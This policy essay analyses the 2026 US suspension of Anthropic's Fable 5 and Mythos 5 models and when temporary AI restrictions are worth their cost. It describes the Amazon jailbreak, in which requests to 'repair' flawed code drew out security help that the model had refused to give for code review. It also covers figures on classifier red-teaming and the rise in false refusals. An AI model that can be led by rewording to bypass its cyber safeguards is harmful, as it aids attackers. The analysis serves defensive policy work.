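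Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and Fable 5 to everyone else. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

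Within days of the release, the researcher Pliny the Liberator said he had jailbroken the model and leaked its system prompt. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak, as VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports.

A separate report from researchers at Amazon had more effect. The Financial Express article *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which collects accounts from several American newspapers, says Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Officials said they then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to do so and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

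Both accounts could be true if the 90 minutes came at the end of a day of less specific talks. The difference matters for judging whether Anthropic could have fixed the problem first. According to its 2025 figures, retraining and evaluating a classifier takes at least 90 minutes, not including deployment.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before providing either model to any foreign person, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic says it suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

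Better identity checks might not have kept Fable 5 available to Americans. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Amodei said the order meant the model couldn't remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Scientific American in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that he also thinks the government wanted to stop Americans from using the model.

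Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model stopped working at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and he received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed public account of the Amazon report. She runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic gave her a copy of the report, and she believes she is the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her.

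Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains the concern that an attacker could use code repair to look for weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Moussouris replies that defenders need this help every day. In her view, the model was working as intended and nobody had bypassed anything.

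The technique was still a jailbreak under the usual definition, because rewording a request got help that the safeguards had just refused. That help may have been harmless. Anthropic calls it a borderline case, in which the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocks as part of its safety margin.

On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test repairs. Both may be describing the same code, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

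Accounts of Amazon's role conflict. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while WIRED's source said Amazon found the jailbreak through regular tests of software that runs on its systems. WIRED quoted a White House official as saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the treasury secretary about the flaws, but the Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only broader concerns about advanced models. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

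It is also unclear whom Amazon told first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon first shared its findings with Anthropic, but the Miami Herald says Amazon went to the government first. If the Herald is right, Anthropic lost some of the short time it had for a fix. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had little obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

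### The dispute over severity

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's fullest public explanation the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's cyber capabilities. Officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem.

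Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if every such finding led to a recall, companies could hardly release new models. It later wrote that it had "moved quickly" to block the technique, but did not address the claim that Amodei had initially refused.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. They argued that the Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models could review code similarly. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help finding and repairing flaws.

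Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the government suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Financial Express adds that the group may have used Amazon's jailbreak, which Albergotti's article does not say. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the suspicion to a brief incident several weeks earlier.

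| Claim | Who makes it | Other support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The technique reached only routine defensive work | Anthropic | Moussouris agrees, having read the report |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic, from its own tests | The letter's signatories say other models can do similar work, but Moussouris says they had not read the report |
| The jailbreak gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities | Sacks | No published demonstration |
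| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak | Sacks | CNAS says only that Anthropic did not fix it immediately |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | One unnamed source | None; Anthropic says officials never raised it when they discussed the jailbreak |

Anthropic says Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. It also says all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

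These results are good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique, because a task that every model can do doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have done better than the others on a harder one. The government's worry makes most sense if it was about harder tasks, since a rewording that got past the safeguards once might also have unlocked abilities that only Mythos has.

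thezvi, who considers the government's case absurd, proposes an experiment that could settle this. Testers would take real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would then try to exploit it, using Fable 5 with the technique, and testers would compare the result with attempts using the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its account describes no test of this kind. Even so, thezvi thinks Anthropic should have withdrawn the model when officials asked and argued its case afterwards.

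### How long the fix took

Anthropic trained a new classifier that targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker.

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic alone and covers only the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles reworded versions. In the 2024 experiments on rapid response, even the best defence did worse against altered attacks than familiar ones. Anthropic says government researchers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of a favourable government judgement, and it raises the question of why the old safeguards had justified a shutdown.

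Anthropic hasn't said how long the classifier took to build. It mentions only about two weeks of work with the government and partners, which included reviewing the evidence. The dates at which access returned give a rough upper limit:

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington | 3 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
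| 27 June | Press reports say some agencies have cleared Fable 5 | 15 |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own products | 19 |

On 27 June, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5, while other agencies had decided that it could safely return. If those agencies based their decision on the new classifier, Anthropic had finished it in at most 15 days and spent the last few days of the suspension waiting for approval. It may have finished much sooner, since in 2025 it allowed one to ten days for most classifier updates.

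Factors other than the classifier accounted for part of the wait. In his letter about Mythos 5, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" on risks and cleared the model for "certain trusted partners". Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so its earlier return depended more on who would use it than on what it would refuse. The two sides were also negotiating about future releases. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

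Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. It gave no test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier contributed to the decision.

### Whether the shutdown stopped the jailbreak from spreading

No published account identifies an attack that used the Amazon technique or shows that the technique was circulating before 12 June. According to CNAS, researchers at other companies also jailbroke the model. They may have used other methods, but their success suggests that attackers could have found something similar without seeing Amazon's report.

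Copying of the jailbreak between users would be hard to measure, because programmers routinely ask AI models to repair code. Many such requests in the logs could mean that the jailbreak was spreading or that programmers were doing ordinary work. Anthropic had the logs because it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It has published no count of how often anyone used the technique.

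If the technique had been spreading, the shutdown would have prevented a great deal of use. Suppose ten people had it on the day of release and the number doubled daily, as in the earlier illustration. Closing the model after four days would limit total use to about 215 user-days. Leaving it open for another ten days while engineers built a fix would raise the total to about 41,200. These figures are hypothetical, since the formula assumes a jailbreak that spreads quickly and there is no evidence that this one spread quickly.

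The dispute made the technique widely known. Moussouris described it publicly on 15 June, and news outlets repeated the wording in their headlines. By then the public could not use Fable 5, and the new classifier was in service before access returned. The suspension therefore protected the model during the weeks when the most people were learning about the technique, although few of them would have heard of it without the suspension.

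People who wanted this kind of help could also use Anthropic's other models, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, all of which remained available. If Anthropic's tests are right, all of these could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, so the shutdown would hardly have hindered an attacker who wanted only that. Nearly all the recent misuse cases that Anthropic has reported involved its older models, which the order didn't affect.

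The same reasoning weakens part of the case against the shutdown. The open letter argued that Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good at security work, but that it was dangerous to take "the best capabilities" away from defenders. If other models were nearly as good, defenders could switch to them too. The loss was probably greatest for Glasswing partners that used Mythos 5, because that model did work that Fable 5 refused. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it gave little reason to cut off organisations that Anthropic had already trusted with a less restricted model.

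### What the suspension cost

Subscribers lost most of a trial period to the suspension. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its paid plans until 22 June, after which users would have to buy credits. Subscribers had the model for less than four days of that 14-day period. When it returned, Anthropic included it for up to half of each subscriber's weekly limit until 7 July, and later extended this to 12 July. Subscribers therefore got back about as many days as they had lost.

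Businesses that depended on Fable 5 also had to decide whether to move their work elsewhere without knowing whether the interruption would last a few days or several months. In mid-June, prediction markets implied a 12% chance that the model would return by 19 June and about a 55% chance that it would return by 1 July, according to thezvi.

Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that went undiscovered while the models were offline between 12 and 26 June. The available figures show only what the models can do for defenders. Scientific American reports that Mozilla used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of its Firefox browser.

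Organisations outside the US waited longer for access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says losing access held back allies' cyber capabilities. Britain asked for an exemption and the US refused, according to a report that thezvi quotes. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Swire argues that such delays also harm the US, because American banks and companies are connected to foreign ones that attackers can break into first.

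No source gives a figure for Anthropic's lost revenue. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers and installing downloadable models. He was campaigning against the order, so his account may not be typical. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, dedicated staff for joint research, and computing power for government tests. These commitments will cost it money, but Anthropic had already worked with government testers for almost two years and may have wanted to do some of this anyway.

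Anthropic admits that, since access returned, the new classifier has flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says it did. She had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which is harder to reconcile with the 99% figure, unless users can easily reword the request again.

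Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which discloses a tie to Amazon's board. Probably only the coding complaints concern the new classifier, since a separate one screens biology questions.

### Fable 5 after its return

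Anthropic promised to refine the classifier over the following weeks to better separate misuse from legitimate work. The change it announced in August loosened the biology safeguards, which would not have helped programmers whose requests the cyber classifier wrongly flagged.

It also opened its HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and published the draft severity scale. The programme's announcement set no date for publishing results. *AI Security Leaderboard*'s testers failed to find a universal jailbreak that summer, but this doesn't rule out narrower ones like Amazon's.

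The suspension doesn't seem to have driven subscribers away from Fable 5 for good. From 20 July, Anthropic permanently included it in its more expensive plans, for up to half of a subscriber's limits, and gave users on cheaper plans a one-time $100 credit. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the decision mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The government had also scrutinized OpenAI, requiring a preview of the GPT-5.6 models' capabilities before their wide release in July.

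## When a temporary restriction is worth its cost

A temporary restriction is worth keeping while the harm it prevents each day exceeds the benefit that legitimate users lose each day. The harm should include only what people couldn't do with other available tools, because a restriction on one model doesn't stop them from using another. The lost benefit should likewise exclude what users can get from other tools, so a programmer who can do the same work with a different model loses only the time it takes to switch.

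Let H be the expected harm per day from the jailbreak, o the share of that harm that people could cause with other tools, s the share of harmful use that the restriction stops, and L the benefit lost per day. The restriction passes if:

s · (1 − o) · H > L

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that each day a jailbreak remains usable, there is a 0.1% chance that someone uses it for a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 million a day. If 60% of that harm would occur anyway through other tools, the jailbreak adds $800,000 of expected harm a day.

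The developer has two options. A narrow restriction stops unverified users from getting help with attack code. It prevents 75% of the added harm and costs legitimate users $200,000 a day. A full suspension prevents all of the added harm and costs $5 million a day. The table also shows the results for a more damaging attack, with everything else unchanged.

| Damage from an attack | Restriction | Added harm prevented per day | Benefit lost per day | Net gain per day |
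| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion | Narrow | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| $2 billion | Full | $0.8 million | $5 million | −$4.2 million |
| $20 billion | Narrow | $6 million | $0.2 million | $5.8 million |
| $20 billion | Full | $8 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| $60 billion | Narrow | $18 million | $0.2 million | $17.8 million |
| $60 billion | Full | $24 million | $5 million | $19 million |

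If the damage would be $2 billion, the narrow restriction is worth its cost but the suspension is not. At $60 billion, the suspension is worth its cost and is the better choice.

With damage of $20 billion, the suspension passes the rule but is still a mistake, because moving to it from the narrow restriction would prevent another $2 million of harm a day and cost another $4.8 million. A developer therefore has to compare each restriction with the next milder one as well as with doing nothing. The suspension then becomes worthwhile only when the damage exceeds $48 billion. If the narrow restriction stopped 95% of the harm instead of 75%, that threshold would rise to $240 billion, so building good narrow controls before an emergency makes a shutdown much harder to justify.

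The inputs also change from day to day. If the number of people with the jailbreak doubles daily, a restriction that fails the test on Monday may pass it on Friday. A developer that expects this may have reason to act sooner, because an early restriction may slow the spread and prevent harm later in the week. The disruption from a restriction can also grow the longer it lasts. Many businesses can manage without a model for a day, but after two weeks some will have moved their work elsewhere.

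In a real case, the estimate of H could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it may be easier to work backwards from the cost. In the example, a suspension that costs $5 million a day can be worthwhile only if the jailbreak adds at least that much expected harm a day, and staff can ask whether any plausible attack would add that much.

### How false positives add up

A small increase in refusals affects many people on a busy service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first paper on this type of safeguard, found that classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that would mean 380,000 more refusals a day. If each one wasted 50 cents' worth of the user's time, the total would be $190,000 a day, close to the cost of the narrow restriction in the example.

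That rate is a rough estimate because it represents only about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rate per request could also differ from the rate per conversation. In return, the classifiers raised the share of test jailbreaks refused from 14% to over 95%.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, refused 0.05% of requests, which would be 50,000 out of 100 million a day. If a developer tightened such a system in an emergency until it refused 0.38%, it would block another 330,000 requests a day.

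Anthropic's later paper also compares the new system with an intermediate design that refused even less, 0.036% of traffic. The new system would refuse 14,000 more of every 100 million requests, but testers found serious weaknesses in it less often: one in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000. (A weakness counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.) The difference in how often testers found weaknesses could easily be due to chance. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one serious weakness in the new one. A developer often has to accept a known number of extra refusals for an uncertain gain in protection.

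### Two kinds of harm

When harm accumulates over many uses, a quick fix may be enough without restricting access. If a jailbreak causes $50,000 of fraud a day and engineers can fix it in two days, the fraud will total about $100,000. A restriction that costs legitimate users $200,000 a day would do more harm than the fraud.

If one success could be catastrophic, average daily harm is a less helpful measure, because all the harm could happen on a single day. A restriction, like a retrained classifier, may also come too late. If an attacker needs the model's help for three days and the developer takes five days to notice, a restriction on the fifth day can stop later attackers but not the first. To stop the first, the developer needs protection that was in place before anyone found the jailbreak, such as a wide safety margin or a rule that only verified users can access the most dangerous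 capabilities.

### Combining effort and response time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could combine attackers' effort and its own response time in one estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

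The developer begins by paying testers to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It records how many answers each tester gets and how long evading the safeguards takes. It then calculates the expected harm per year:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying.

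Safeguards reduce the risk by making attempts take longer. Without safeguards, someone who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the person reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and some people will have given up by then.

The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model in service and subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never released the model. The result is the harm the model adds. Like the decision rule, this method excludes harm that people could cause without the model.

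An invented example shows the effect of a jailbreak. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack that requires 100 answers from a model, and that each can ask five questions a day. Half of them would persist for the 20 days this takes, and 5% of those who get all the answers would succeed, which makes 0.5 successful attacks a year. If safeguards add 40 days, and only 10% of people would persist for 60 days, the number falls to 0.1. Suppose also that there would be 0.05 successful attacks a year without the model. The model then adds 0.05 attacks a year with working safeguards, but 0.45 if a universal jailbreak removes the delay.

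The risk rises gradually because attackers still need weeks to use the model's answers. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore act in time.

This argument relies heavily on the promise to restrict access, because if engineers can't fix the jailbreak within the month, a restriction is the only way left to keep the risk below the limit.

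Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes famous. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month would be far too long, and they leave such cases as an open problem. The method also doesn't measure how much a restriction harms legitimate users, so a developer would still need to estimate L.

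### Objections to restrictions

Attackers can often switch to another model, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. The decision rule accounts for this through o. If other tools can do everything the jailbreak makes possible, no restriction passes. But switching may take time, and the other model may need its own jailbreak or do the work less well. If two companies' models share a weakness, restricting only one may prevent almost nothing, while restricting both could prevent most of the harm, so the companies need to act together.

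Many security professionals object that restrictions hurt defenders most, because defenders' work resembles an attacker's. The best response is to exempt them. The US government exempted some users of Mythos 5 in June 2026, but only after two weeks. An exemption agreed in advance could have spared them the wait. Small security teams may not qualify for exemptions, so their losses still count against a restriction. If they would have used the model to fix flaws that attackers later exploit, the restriction also causes some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

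A shutdown can draw attention to the jailbreak. In the earlier illustration, a partial restriction did more harm than good when there was enough publicity. A full suspension at least prevents anyone from using the jailbreak on that model during the suspension. A milder measure is to change a classifier's threshold, which a developer can often do without drawing attention to the reason. The government or developer could announce which users a restriction affects and when it will end, but keep the technique confidential until a fix is in service. Outsiders would then have less evidence to challenge the decision with, so an independent expert should see the technique.

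Temporary limits may also become permanent. The order against Anthropic required licences "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order ended after 18 days, but the extra refusals from Anthropic's new classifier continued. An expiry date would help with both problems, because the restriction would end unless someone presented new evidence for it, and the developer would have to review any stricter classifier settings at the same time.

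Researchers may not report what they find if they fear losing their accounts, so a developer can give them accounts that it doesn't ban. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, testers are paid large sums for successful jailbreaks. They receive a warning when an ordinary user would have lost access, and the developer adjusts their results to include the time needed to get a new account. The safety case describes paid testers at a hypothetical company, so it doesn't show that independent researchers would trust a similar promise. Researchers may also worry that a report will lead the government to shut down a model they depend on, as Amazon's report did. Clear limits on when a report can lead to a shutdown might reassure them.

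### Who should decide

The developer, an industry body or a regulator could decide when to restrict a model.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Has the logs and controls, so it can act within minutes | Loses revenue from a restriction and judges its own product |
| Industry body | Can apply one rule to several companies, so none loses customers by acting alone | Depends on companies' cooperation unless the law gives it authority |
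| Regulator | Can compel a company to act and may have secret intelligence | Often knows less about the model and its users |

Developers are best placed to impose narrow restrictions because they can see who is using a jailbreak and quickly reverse a mistake. Their judgement is least reliable when a restriction would be expensive for them, so outside authority matters most for broad restrictions.

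The Frontier Model Forum lets companies share information about jailbreaks, but its published work doesn't describe any power to restrict a member's model. The US might create a body with more authority. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. The watchdog would vet the safety of AI models with input from the industry.

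Regulators can have conflicts of interest too. Before the order against Fable 5, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This gave people a reason to doubt the government's motives, though it doesn't prove that the dispute influenced the order. A regulator could answer such doubts more easily if it had to publish its criteria and evidence.

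### Powers in the United States

The US government's main tested power is export control, which limits the goods and technologies companies can send abroad. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used two provisions against Anthropic. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

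These provisions probably do not cover a hosted model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. An earlier rule covered only model weights. The department also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks this power now.

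Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government has since withdrawn the controls, so the case may end without a ruling on whether they were legal.

Export controls are also poorly suited to the problem. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that they regulate transfers across borders, while an American developer can keep its model in the US and still serve users everywhere. They also sort people by nationality, which has little to do with who is using a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept access under the order.

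Most other federal arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for companies to work with the government before they release advanced models. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes this process as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If that is right, a company may agree to a restriction without a formal order, and the public may never see the evidence for the restriction.

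In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns developers' ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing models before release. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, as of 1 December, it was still unclear what Democrats would do about AI. They think the states may act sooner.

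### Powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power to request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* sets out. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk to the EU if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

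Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The EU's general rules on unsafe products also give developers procedural rights, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

These provisions give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June, but they are not designed for a jailbreak that spreads within days. Article 93 sets no timetable for an emergency, and an evaluation and a dialogue could easily take longer than retraining a classifier. The developer would therefore probably have to impose the first restriction itself. The Commission's power is more useful if the developer refuses to act or can't find a fix.

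### Why rules should come first

The American order gave Anthropic little time to prepare and no published standard to meet. CNAS has proposed a standing process to make such decisions predictable. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

Setting rules in advance would save time because much of the decision doesn't depend on the particular jailbreak. A developer can use shadow deployment to count how many harmless requests a stricter classifier would refuse. It can also ask important customers how much they would lose from a day without the model. In an emergency, staff would then mainly need to estimate H, o and how well each restriction would stop the new jailbreak.

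With advance rules, developers also know what controls to build. If Anthropic had known that an order might depend on nationality, it could have prepared a way to check nationality or explained to officials why it couldn't. Mondaq suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that all developers would know when to expect controls.

A fixed rule may not suit a new kind of jailbreak, so officials and developers should be able to depart from it, provided they explain why and set a date to review the decision.

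### When to lift a restriction

The conditions for ending a restriction should be set when it is imposed. When the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, its letter referred to "appropriate safeguards" but gave no measurable standard. The EU's method is clearer because binding commitments can formally close a case, although the commitments still need to be testable.

One test of a fix is whether it stops both the reported jailbreak and altered versions of it. If independent testers try 300 randomly chosen variants and none works, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variants would succeed. That result applies only to the kinds of variants they tried. Attackers will look for others, so the testers also need time to search freely.

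The developer could measure the results of that search with the effort curves that Clymer and colleagues use. If skilled testers needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards before the incident and one hour with the new jailbreak, the developer could keep the restriction until they again need close to 40 hours. This kind of testing is expensive but can be quick. Fifty people working a 35-hour week could match the roughly 1,700 hours that testers spent attacking the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

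The developer should also limit how many harmless requests the new classifier may block. Otherwise, the classifier could keep much of the restriction in place after the developer formally lifts it.

A restriction may also need to end before the fix is ready. If a competitor releases a model that openly provides the same capability, o rises and the restriction prevents less harm. If customers begin to abandon important work, L rises. In either case, the developer can switch to a narrower restriction and continue working on the fix.

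The developer can restore access in stages, starting with verified users whose work depends most on the model, and watch their traffic for signs that the jailbreak still works before readmitting everyone else. But verified users are less likely than others to attempt misuse, so a week without such signs is only weak evidence that the fix will hold once the public has access.
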